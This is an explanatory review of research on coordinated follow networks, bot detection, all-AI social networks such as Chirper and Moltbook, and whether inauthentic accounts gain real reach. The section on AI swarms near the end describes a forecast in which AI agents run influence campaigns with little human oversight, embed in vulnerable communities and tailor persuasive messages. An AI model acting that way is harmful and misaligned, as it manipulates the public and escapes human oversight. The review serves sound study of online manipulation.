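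Login records would be especially useful for the "freemium" follower services that Shah and colleagues studied, where real people hand over their passwords. The records could show a person using an account from a phone while the service logs in to it and thousands of others from its own machines. The platform would then know which follows to remove. But a shared device does not prove deception, since a marketing agency may openly manage dozens of clients' accounts from one office.

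## Surveys of ordinary users and of all-AI networks

A detector that looks for unusual follow patterns is useful only if ordinary accounts seldom have them. Hironaka and colleagues supply a baseline, because they sampled Twitter users without looking for bots. They took 48,830 accounts that had posted in English during three days in July 2021 and placed each on a map by r_in and r_out, the shares of its followers and of the accounts it follows that are mutual. They then named the four corners of the map:

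| Group | r_in | r_out | Share of users | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circulating | 0.75 or more | 0.75 or more | 9.5% | Replying and chatting |
| Feeding | 0.25 or less | 0.75 or more | 2.9% | Broadcasting to a large audience |
| Accumulating | 0.75 or more | 0.25 or less | 8.2% | Reading and retweeting, with few followers |
| Flowing | 0.25 or less | 0.25 or less | 11.6% | Retweeting, often news |
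| None of these | in between | in between | 67.9% | Mixed |

Nearly one user in ten was in the Circulating group, where follow-back accounts and rings of mutually following bots would also appear. The median member had 613 followers and followed 614 accounts. Words associated with the group included "moot" (slang for a mutual follower), "bestie", "ily" (I love you), "birthday" and "goodnight", which sound like friends and fans talking. The researchers believe the group contains both real communities and coordinated accounts, but they didn't test any account for automation.

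The word lists need careful reading because they rest on a chi-square score, which is high whether a group uses a word unusually often or unusually rarely. "Bestie" and "moot" also scored high for the Flowing group, most likely because its members, who have few mutual links, rarely use these words.

The Circulating group also looks very closed, with 91.5% of its members' follows going to other members. That figure seems to count only links among the four corner groups, because Flowing users sent 67.8% of their follows to Feeding users and 23.8% to each other, leaving at most 8.4% for the two-thirds of users in the middle of the map. The group is also closed partly by definition, since someone who gets a follow back from at least three-quarters of the accounts they follow can't be following many celebrities or newspapers. Still, Circulating users made up only 30% of the accounts in the four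 corners, so 91.5% is well above an even spread.

Hironaka and colleagues argue that users form a continuum rather than separate types. When they divided the map into 100 cells, the medians of most properties changed gradually from one cell to the next. Likes and retweets peaked away from the corners, at an r_in of about 0.5 to 0.7 and an r_out of about 0.6 to 0.9. Gradual medians don't rule out distinct groups, because a cell could contain both friends and bots and still have a median close to its neighbours'. But they do mean that any cut-off for "suspiciously reciprocal" is arbitrary, since an account with an r_in of 0.74 behaves much like one with 0.76.

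### The base-rate problem

Suppose a platform flags every account in the Circulating corner. Suppose also that 1% of all users are coordinated bots and that the rule catches 90% of them. Out of 100,000 users, the rule flags 9,500. There are 1,000 bots, of which it catches 900, so the share of flagged accounts that are bots is

900/9,500 ≈ 9.5%.

About nine in ten flagged accounts are not bots, even though the rule misses few bots. This proportion depends heavily on the assumed share of bots among users. If 0.1% of users were bots, fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would be a bot, and if 5% were, nearly half would be.

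The assumed 90% is also high. The average fox8 bot had 74 followers and followed about 140 accounts. Even if it followed all of its followers back, its r_out would be only 74/140 = 0.53, too low for the Circulating corner. The Russian election accounts, with a median of 122 followers and 121 accounts followed, could be in that corner only if most of their links were mutual, which the published figures don't show.

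### Follow links among AI agents

Even if people often have many mutual links, a normal amount of reciprocity might still suggest that an account is human. Chirper, a social network similar to X on which every account is an agent run by a language model, is a good place to test this. A person writes a short description of the agent's character, and the platform runs the agent. At each step the agent picks an action from a list that includes posting, liking, following and unfollowing.

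Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed a year of data on 32,000 of these agents and found that 42.8% of their follow links were mutual. That is close to the 42% another team reported for Twitter in 2014. Their count of 223,713 mutual pairs implies a total of about 1.05 million follow links. If the agents had followed each other at random, about 0.1% of the links would have been mutual, roughly the same as the network's density.

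An ordinary rate of mutual following is therefore no evidence that accounts are human. The match with Twitter supports no stronger conclusion, because published figures for Twitter range from 22% to 58%, and almost any moderate rate would match one of them. Hashemi and Macy also seem to have counted follows when they happened. If agents later unfollowed each other, the share of mutual links at any one time would be lower than the reported share.

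The distribution of links per agent looked less human. Most agents had few followers and a few had very many, as on Twitter, but an unusually large number had between 10 and 25. The same bump appeared in the number of accounts followed and in the network of mutual links. Earlier researchers had seen such bumps on platforms used by people and attributed them to bots, and Hashemi and Macy suggest that the pattern could help detect AI agents. They looked for a cause in the platform's rules and found none. However, a default list of accounts to follow can also produce a bump, and the pattern is weak evidence about any one account because many people have 10 to 25 followers.

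They also conclude that Chirper is not a "small world", a network with tight clusters and short paths between accounts. This is doubtful, because Chirper appears to have both features. Its average path was 3.00 steps, compared with 2.95 in a random network with the same follower counts. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) found that clustering on Chirper was consistently higher than in randomised versions of the network.

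Fadaei and colleagues followed about 20,000 English-language agents for a year and found that the share of mutual links rose substantially. They had no record of unfollows, so their weekly networks include every follow ever made, and once a follow is returned, the link counts as mutual from then on. By the last week, the distribution of follower counts had a broad peak in the middle, similar to the one Hashemi and Macy found. The two studies cover the same platform over nearly the same period, so they don't confirm each other independently.

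Both studies found that agents tend to follow agents like themselves. Hashemi and Macy compared posts at the time of following and found that an agent's posts were on average 1.91 times as similar to those of the agents it followed as to those of agents it didn't. Clusters of similar bots can therefore form without anyone arranging who follows whom. One company runs all of Chirper's automated agents, but they don't pretend to be people, and nobody seems to have planned their links.

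### Replies are not follows

Other all-AI networks have attracted more attention than Chirper but are less useful for studying following. The best known is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that Meta later bought. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first weeks and reported a reciprocity of 3.3%, which they contrast with 22% on Twitter. But the Moltbook figure counts interactions between agents, while the Twitter figure counts follows. The two are not directly comparable, because people can follow each other without replying to each other's posts.

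Even for replies, the figure varies between studies. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a reciprocity of 19.7% in a smaller network of 5,981 agents. Both figures are shares of links that are returned, so a difference in definition can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the two datasets cover different agents.

Moltbook's design also makes it poor evidence of how agents behave on their own. Every 30 minutes, an agent fetches a file of instructions from the platform and carries them out. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files and found that agents changed their behaviour at once when a required step or a limit changed, but ignored general advice such as to upvote good posts. A rule requiring agents to follow back would presumably raise reciprocity just as quickly.

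Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, report follower counts and found that a small minority of agents held most of the followers. Followers correlated moderately (0.43) with karma, Moltbook's reputation score, which they took as a sign that agents follow others who have earned trust. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.001 in a far larger dataset, where the agent with the most karma had posted only four times. Their results make the trust explanation hard to believe. Neither study reports who followed whom.

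On AI-Gram, a network of 1,007 agents that post pictures, agents can follow each other and see who has followed them. In *AI-Gram*, Shin (2026) combines follows, likes and comments in a single graph, weighting a follow three times as heavily as a like. This suits a study of social ties in general, but the graph doesn't show how many follows were mutual. For now, Chirper is the only one of these networks with a published figure for that.

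### Coordination without bots

Chirper has automation without any evident plan, whereas people often coordinate without automation. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies that found little or no correlation between how coordinated accounts were and how automated they seemed. It gives fan communities as an example of harmless coordination by people, and activist campaigns as an example of authentic coordination. A person with one fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. The Korean fans that Elmas and colleagues studied may be another case of coordination without bots.

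Researchers often describe accounts as coordinated when they are only similar. Cinelli and colleagues studied 11.3 million tweets about the British general election of 2019. They compared the tweets that each pair of accounts had retweeted, giving more weight to obscure ones, and treated the accounts in the most similar 1% of pairs as coordinated. This rule always labels some accounts as coordinated, even if nobody has planned anything, because some pairs must be in the top 1%. Two keen supporters of the same party might well retweet the same obscure posts. Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have had only limited success in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic coordination.

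### Bursts and clusters on Bluesky

Platform design can produce the same follow patterns as a botnet. Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, introduced "starter packs" in June 2024. A starter pack is a list of up to 150 accounts that any user can create, with a button to follow them all at once. If all 150 members of a pack press the button, they create 150 × 149 = 22,350 follow links, and every member has at least 149 followers. In the follow graph, these links are identical to those among 150 bots that all follow each other.

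Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, estimated that starter packs had created 309 million follow links by the end of 2024, about 20% of all links on Bluesky. Only 1.1 million users (4.4%) had pressed the "Follow all" button, so each had followed about 280 accounts this way on average. Nearly 94% of these links were still in place at the end of the year.

The starter-pack button also produces bursts of follows, which Bluesky records in batches of up to 50, so dozens of simultaneous follows are normal there. Bluesky doesn't record the use of starter packs, so Balduf and colleagues inferred it by matching each batch to the pack whose members it most resembled. This method misses people who follow a pack's members one at a time. It could also mistake some other bulk follows for starter-pack use, because they matched nearly every batch to a pack and the median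 overlap score was only 0.75 out of 1.

On Bluesky, 1,000 people can follow exactly the same hundred accounts with one click each, by using a starter pack. Christos Faloutsos, one of the researchers behind Fraudar, thought such an overlap nearly impossible. The most popular pack, a list of "pro-democracy accounts", created 7 million follow links. Since each click adds at most 150 links, users must have clicked it at least 46,000 times. A detector that searches for groups that follow the same accounts would find these users immediately.

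Balduf and colleagues conclude that starter packs tighten existing communities more than they connect separate ones. Part of their evidence is that removing the 309 million links barely shrank the largest set of accounts that can all reach each other along follow links. This is weak evidence, because Bluesky had so many other links that removing the same number at random might not have shrunk the set much either. Stronger evidence is that the removal reduced the number of accounts people followed almost only for those who were in a pack themselves. Starter packs are used mostly by the people listed in them, which is how dense clusters of mutual links form.

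Packs also bring in followers who never chose an account individually. Four weeks after joining a pack, members had gained 85% more followers than similar accounts outside any pack. Some pack creators asked people for money to include them, and some users complained that malicious packs tried to look credible by listing well-known accounts without their consent. A bot operator could collect real followers the same way, by placing a few bots in a list of respected names.

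News can cause bursts too. When Bluesky opened to the public on 6 February 2024, more than a million people joined on the first day. Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, counted over 7 million follows the next day, 35 times as many as the day before. Japanese posts rose from 14% of the total to 44%. Thousands of accounts created on the same day, posting in the same language and following each other within hours would normally look suspicious, but that week they were mostly to be expected.

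One account followed others 167,220 times in the four weeks after the opening, or about once every 14 seconds, day and night. Starter packs didn't exist yet, so the account almost certainly used software to do this. That doesn't show that software wrote its posts or that its owner was deceiving anyone. Nogara and colleagues found that five of the ten accounts that followed the most others after the opening were still in good standing. Of the other five, Bluesky had suspended one and flagged two as spam, and two had been deleted.

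### Who can still get follow data

Only X has its complete follow graph. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, and by 2025 the company's data service for researchers no longer supplied follower lists. Small collections remain possible; Voltsichina and van der Noordaa gathered the followers of 21 Hungarian accounts in 2026. The survey by Hironaka and colleagues, which retrieved complete lists for nearly 50,000 users in two days, depended on access that X has since withdrawn.

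Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can also request data, including non-public data, from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. They apply through a national regulator and must show that they need the data for a specific project. The data could in principle include follow links. However, the process suits a study planned well in advance better than a quick check of a suspicious cluster, and it doesn't help journalists or hobbyists who aren't attached to a research organisation.

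Access to data from the all-AI networks varies. Chirper's owners gave both research teams access. Moltbook has a public data service, but because of its limits, Ting and colleagues could collect only 3,050 of the 10,000 posts they had planned.

Bluesky is by far the most open. Each user's follows are stored in a public repository, and anyone can read a live stream of every new follow, like and post, called the Firehose, without logging in. Balduf and colleagues used both to reconstruct the whole network, with 25 million users and 1.55 billion follow links, as it stood at any point in the second half of 2024. The stream also shows which of two accounts followed first and how long the other took to follow back. Researchers can therefore measure follow-backs across the entire network without setting up honeypots.

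## Whether fake connections bring real reach

A complete follow graph shows whose posts could appear in whose feed, but not whether anybody read them, shared them or changed their mind. Researchers' bots raised their follower counts and influence scores just by following and retweeting each other. To measure real influence, researchers need evidence of what people outside the botnet saw or did. They have looked for this evidence using simulations, retweet records, and surveys linked to people's Twitter feeds.

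### A simulated social network

*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents SimSoM, a simulation in which accounts run by "bad actors" try to fill authentic users' feeds with low-quality messages. These accounts can represent bots, people or a mix of both.

In a 2023 preprint, Truong and colleagues took the follow links among authentic users from real Twitter data. They used 10,006 accounts that had each shared at least ten news links in June 2017, including at least one from a low-quality source. On average, each account followed about 180 of the others. The researchers then added about 500 bad actors, nearly all of which followed three other bad actors and no authentic users.

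At each step of the simulation, one account either posts a new message or reshares one from its feed, with equal probability. The message then appears at the top of its followers' feeds. A feed holds only 15 messages, so new ones push out the oldest. The probability that a user who reshares something picks message m is

P(m) = a(m) × e(m) × r(m) / Σ a(j) × e(j) × r(j),

where the sum runs over all the messages j in the feed. Here a is the message's appeal, e is the number of times the accounts that the user follows have shared it, and r is its recency, which falls with age. If two messages are equally recent, a user is as likely to reshare one with an appeal of 0.2 that three followed accounts have shared as one with an appeal of 0.6 that only one has shared.

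Each message also has a quality between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect whether users share it. Authentic users' messages average about 0.9, and bad actors' messages are always 0. The simulation runs until the average quality of messages in authentic users' feeds settles.

Infiltration, written γ, is the probability that a given authentic user follows a given bad actor. When γ is 0, the bad actors have only each other as followers, and Truong and colleagues call them "isolated, therefore harmless". At a γ of 10%, the average user follows 50 of the 500 bad actors, which is about 22% of the accounts that user follows. Even if the average fox8 bot's 60 outside followers all belonged to one community of this size, they would amount to a γ of only 0.6%.

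The researchers compared infiltration with two other tactics, flooding and deception. Flooding multiplies the exposure of bad actors' messages, as frequent posting or fake engagement might. Deception gives their messages the maximum appeal of 1, about six times the average for authentic messages.

| Tactic | Infiltration (γ) | Quality compared with no bad actors |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 10% | less than half |
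| Maximum flooding (64 times) | 1% | below 70% |
| Maximum deception | 1% | about 70% |
| Infiltration with maximum flooding or deception | 10% | 40% |
| All three at their maximum | 10% | 30% |

Because quality has no effect on sharing, the last column is roughly the fraction of messages in people's feeds that came from authentic users. With infiltration at 10%, bad actors therefore wrote more than half of the messages in those feeds, although they were only about 22% of the accounts an average user followed. The difference arises partly because authentic users reshare bad actors' messages to their own followers.

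The ranking of the tactics depends partly on the ranges tested. The researchers raised infiltration to 10% but tested flooding and deception alone at 1% infiltration, where the average user followed only five bad actors. The results don't show which tactic would achieve most for the same money or effort.

Links among the bad actors could increase their reach in this model, because bad actors see and reshare each other's messages, which raises e for any user who follows several of them. But the researchers didn't vary these links, so the size of this effect is unknown. The model is evidence of what bots could do with a real audience, but it takes γ as an input, so it doesn't explain how they gain authentic followers or show that following each other would get them any.

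Bad actors also lowered overall quality less by targeting popular users than by gaining followers at random. Their messages crowded popular users' feeds and left most other people's feeds relatively clean. Bad actors who wanted to reach one particular group might still prefer to target it.

SimSoM treats attention as scarce but assumes all users allocate it the same way. In the model, someone who followed a bot only to get a follow in return pays as much attention to its messages as a keen fan does. The short feed captures one limit on attention, because messages disappear faster from the feeds of people who follow many accounts. But users never unfollow or block anyone, and the model leaves out search and the details of platforms' ranking algorithms. It also assumes each exposure has the same chance of leading to a share, whereas people may need to hear some ideas from several sources before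 they pass them on.

*Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) reported that, in the first version of the model, quality fell abruptly once people followed about 1% of the bots. In the 2024 version, even maximum flooding and deception together left quality only somewhat below 70% at that level of infiltration. The supposed tipping point therefore seems to depend on the details of the model.

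### Reconstructing who retweeted from whom

Outside a simulation, researchers can rarely see who viewed a message, so they often count retweets instead. Retweets don't track views consistently. In SimSoM, exposures outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one, but a tenfold increase in reshares went with only about 6.3 times as many exposures for bad actors' messages and 3.6 times as many for authentic ones.

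Twitter's retweet data don't show whose post a user saw before retweeting. If Ana posts a tweet, a bot retweets it and Cem retweets it after seeing the bot's version, the data record that both the bot and Cem retweeted Ana. To reconstruct the path, or "cascade", Cinelli and colleagues assumed that people retweet from whichever account they follow that shared the tweet most recently. If Cem follows both Ana and the bot, this rule attributes his retweet to the bot, although he may have seen Ana's original.

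The rule is especially doubtful for accounts that trade follows. A follow-back account that follows thousands of others may never read a bot's posts, but if it retweets something the bot has just shared, the rule counts the retweet as the bot's influence. The data can therefore show influence that the follow link did not produce.

Cinelli and colleagues reconstructed retweet cascades for 49,331 tweets about the 2019 British election. None of the tweets came from accounts they had labelled as coordinated, but 1,192 of the 205,277 retweeters were coordinated accounts. For each cascade, they removed the coordinated accounts and counted how many ordinary accounts no longer had a path back to the original tweet. In one cascade of 911 accounts, 108 were coordinated, and removing them cut off 82% of the ordinary retweeters, or about 660. In another, 16 of the 20 accounts were coordinated, and removing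 them cut off no ordinary retweeters.

Results varied widely across the whole collection, and removing coordinated accounts did not consistently make cascades collapse. Coordinated accounts retweeted after an average of 259 minutes, compared with 354 for other accounts, and had slightly more direct retweeters (0.61 compared with 0.53).

This method may overstate influence because it assumes that everyone downstream would have missed the tweet if the coordinated accounts hadn't shared it. Some of them would probably have seen it elsewhere. The method may also understate influence, since early retweets could have led Twitter to show the tweet to people who didn't follow any of the coordinated accounts.

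Cinelli and colleagues also found that links between coordinated and ordinary accounts levelled off at about 50% of a cascade's links once coordinated accounts made up about half of its members. They concluded that adding more coordinated accounts brings little further benefit. But chance alone could produce much of this pattern. If a share p of the accounts are coordinated and links form at random, the share of links that join the two kinds of account is

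2p(1 − p),

which reaches its maximum of 50% when p is 50%.

### Comparing real accounts with the best placement

Another way to judge coordinated accounts is to estimate how many people they could have reached from better positions in the cascade. *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades* (Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to 4,119 of the British election cascades, defining influence as the number of ordinary accounts that retweeted directly from a coordinated one.

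In the largest cascades, this number was about 10% of all accounts, compared with roughly 60% in simulations of the best possible arrangement. The researchers concluded that coordinated accounts had little influence because there were too few of them and they were badly placed. Their influence looked much more like the result of random placement than of a good strategy.

However, only about 1% of the accounts in the largest cascades were coordinated. If that 1% directly reached 10% of the accounts, each coordinated account had about ten ordinary retweeters on average, while the average account in a cascade has at most about one. Both percentages are rough, but they suggest that the coordinated accounts may have reached many users for their number, even though they fell far short of the ideal.

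In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by keeping the number of coordinated accounts fixed. Their algorithm works upwards from the ends of each cascade, finds the best use of every possible number of coordinated accounts in each branch, and combines the branches. They then divided the accounts' actual influence by the best possible result. Across 4,116 British cascades, this ratio was high in some small cascades but fell to about 10% in larger ones.

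Even this comparison is biased against coordinated accounts, because the algorithm can place one of them in the original author's position. Cinelli and colleagues excluded tweets by coordinated authors, so no coordinated account could actually hold that position. Suppose 100 accounts retweet directly from an author and one of them is coordinated. That account has an influence of 0, as do the other 99, while the best possible placement, as the author, scores 100. The coordinated account's ratio is therefore 0.

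The same paper reports a different result for state-backed campaigns that Twitter had identified. The researchers used networks of who retweeted whom, which included the campaign accounts and, for comparison, ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags. They simulated a message starting from all the coordinated accounts at once. Each account it reached had a 30% chance of passing the message to each of its past retweeters. They repeated the simulation from the same number of random accounts, and again from the same number of accounts in the network's most densely connected core.

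In most of the Iranian campaigns and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, the coordinated accounts spread the message further than the core accounts did. Coordinated accounts in the Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally did less well. The results were similar when the researchers varied the 30% chance between 10% and 90%. Across the 16 networks, the number of coordinated accounts was only weakly correlated (0.14) with how well they did relative to the core.

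The share of coordinated accounts varied greatly among these networks. In the network for the United Arab Emirates, 37% of the accounts were coordinated, so every simulation began with 37% of the network already reached. One of the Russian networks had 7 coordinated accounts among 10,141. The core is also an imperfect standard, since accounts close together in a network may reach many of the same people.

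Di Marco and colleagues extracted one artificial cascade from each campaign's retweet network to check whether the method explained the difference from Britain. They started from the account that could reach the most others and followed the shortest paths outwards. Most of the coordinated accounts again came close to the best possible result, except in very small cascades.

This check doesn't fully separate the effects of the campaigns from the effects of how the cascades were reconstructed. An artificial cascade combines retweets of many different posts, whereas each British cascade follows one tweet and depends on follow links. Neither Cinelli and colleagues nor Di Marco and colleagues repeated the British analysis with another rule for deciding who retweeted from whom. The accounts were also labelled differently. Twitter had linked the campaign accounts to state-backed operations, while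 the British accounts had only retweeted similar things. Di Marco and colleagues say their simulations estimate "structural diffusion potential", meaning how far messages could spread from the accounts' positions, rather than how far they did.

### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

Better evidence about real people comes from a study of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran accounts posing as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users and collected the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. These were the 1.2 billion posts and retweets made over about eight months by the accounts those users followed. The researchers then searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to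 foreign influence campaigns.

The respondents' feeds contained 786,634 such posts, 86% of them from the Russian campaign. One percent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. By these figures, about 15 people had roughly 32,000 Russian posts each in their feeds, or about 140 a day, while the other respondents averaged less than one a day.

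Most exposures came from retweets by ordinary accounts rather than from following a Russian account. Retweets accounted for 75–80% of exposures by election day, so counting only the Russian accounts' followers would have missed most of the audience. About 1% of the Russian accounts were responsible for 89% of the Russian content in respondents' feeds.

In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so many of the most exposed people probably supported Donald Trump already.

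The surveys recorded people's views in April 2016 and just before the election, and a later one recorded how they had voted. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in policy views, perceived polarisation or voting. For voting, they estimated a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. The top of that range is about the same as Trump's 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin. But only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so a change of that size among its users would have moved the whole electorate much less.

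The study could not rule out every kind of effect. It measured posts that could have appeared in people's feeds, not posts they saw. Exposure wasn't random, so an unmeasured difference between people could have hidden an effect. The estimates depend mostly on the few heavily exposed users, and the same posts might have affected other people differently. The study didn't cover Facebook, Instagram or the hacking of political organisations.

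Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had worked, which could have damaged trust in elections. A survey of people exposed to the posts could easily miss this, because news coverage of the campaign reached many people who never saw the posts.

### A forecast about AI swarms

Some researchers expect AI to remove the limits on such campaigns. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue shared goals and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Schroeder and colleagues expect such agents to find vulnerable communities, embed themselves in them and win followers by tailoring messages to local beliefs. They also suggest that agents might work at the edges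 of social networks, so a swarm's most important accounts wouldn't necessarily have large followings.

The article cites the SimSoM paper for the claim that AI agents can win followers, but the paper doesn't test this. Its model assigns followers to bad actors and calculates what happens next. The article also cites experiments in which language models wrote persuasive, personalised text or agents developed shared conventions. These offer better support and make parts of the article's forecast plausible, but none measures how many real followers a swarm could gain.

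The article also predicts that if AI-written posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would favour celebrities and large brands at ordinary people's expense. This reliance would also give bot operators more reason to fake follower counts, but the article cites no study showing that people already rely on them more.

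Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on platform design, business incentives and regulation. They treat the Russian campaign's limited results as a sign of how slow and expensive human-run operations were. However, Eady and colleagues' data suggest that cost wasn't the only limit. Nearly all the Russian accounts had very little reach, and a small group of users received most of the exposure. Cheaper accounts alone wouldn't solve either problem, although agents that adapted well might. An alternative version of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* acknowledges that field experiments still find "modest, if any, attitude shifts".

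Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to work together first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts. Small language models that anyone can download have already made it cheaper to write political posts in the voice of an invented person, but they remain untested in a coordinated real-world campaign.

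The paper focuses on Africa. An estimated 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But journalists, politicians and religious leaders are often online, and they could pass a false impression of public opinion to radio audiences and local communities. Records of social media views would not include people reached this way.

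### What it would take to measure reach

A cluster of mutual follows can be evidence that somebody tried to make accounts look connected, once investigators have ruled out friends, fans and features such as starter packs. To estimate the cluster's reach, they also need to know how many outsiders saw its posts, how often, and whether through a follow, a retweet or a recommendation.

A platform could go further and have its ranking system ignore the links inside the cluster for a random half of outside users. If the other half saw more of the cluster's posts, the links would be producing real reach. Researchers without a platform's data could repeat Eady and colleagues' method with volunteers, but lists of followed accounts would miss posts that X's "For You" feed recommends from other accounts. The researchers would need to record what appeared on the volunteers' screens.
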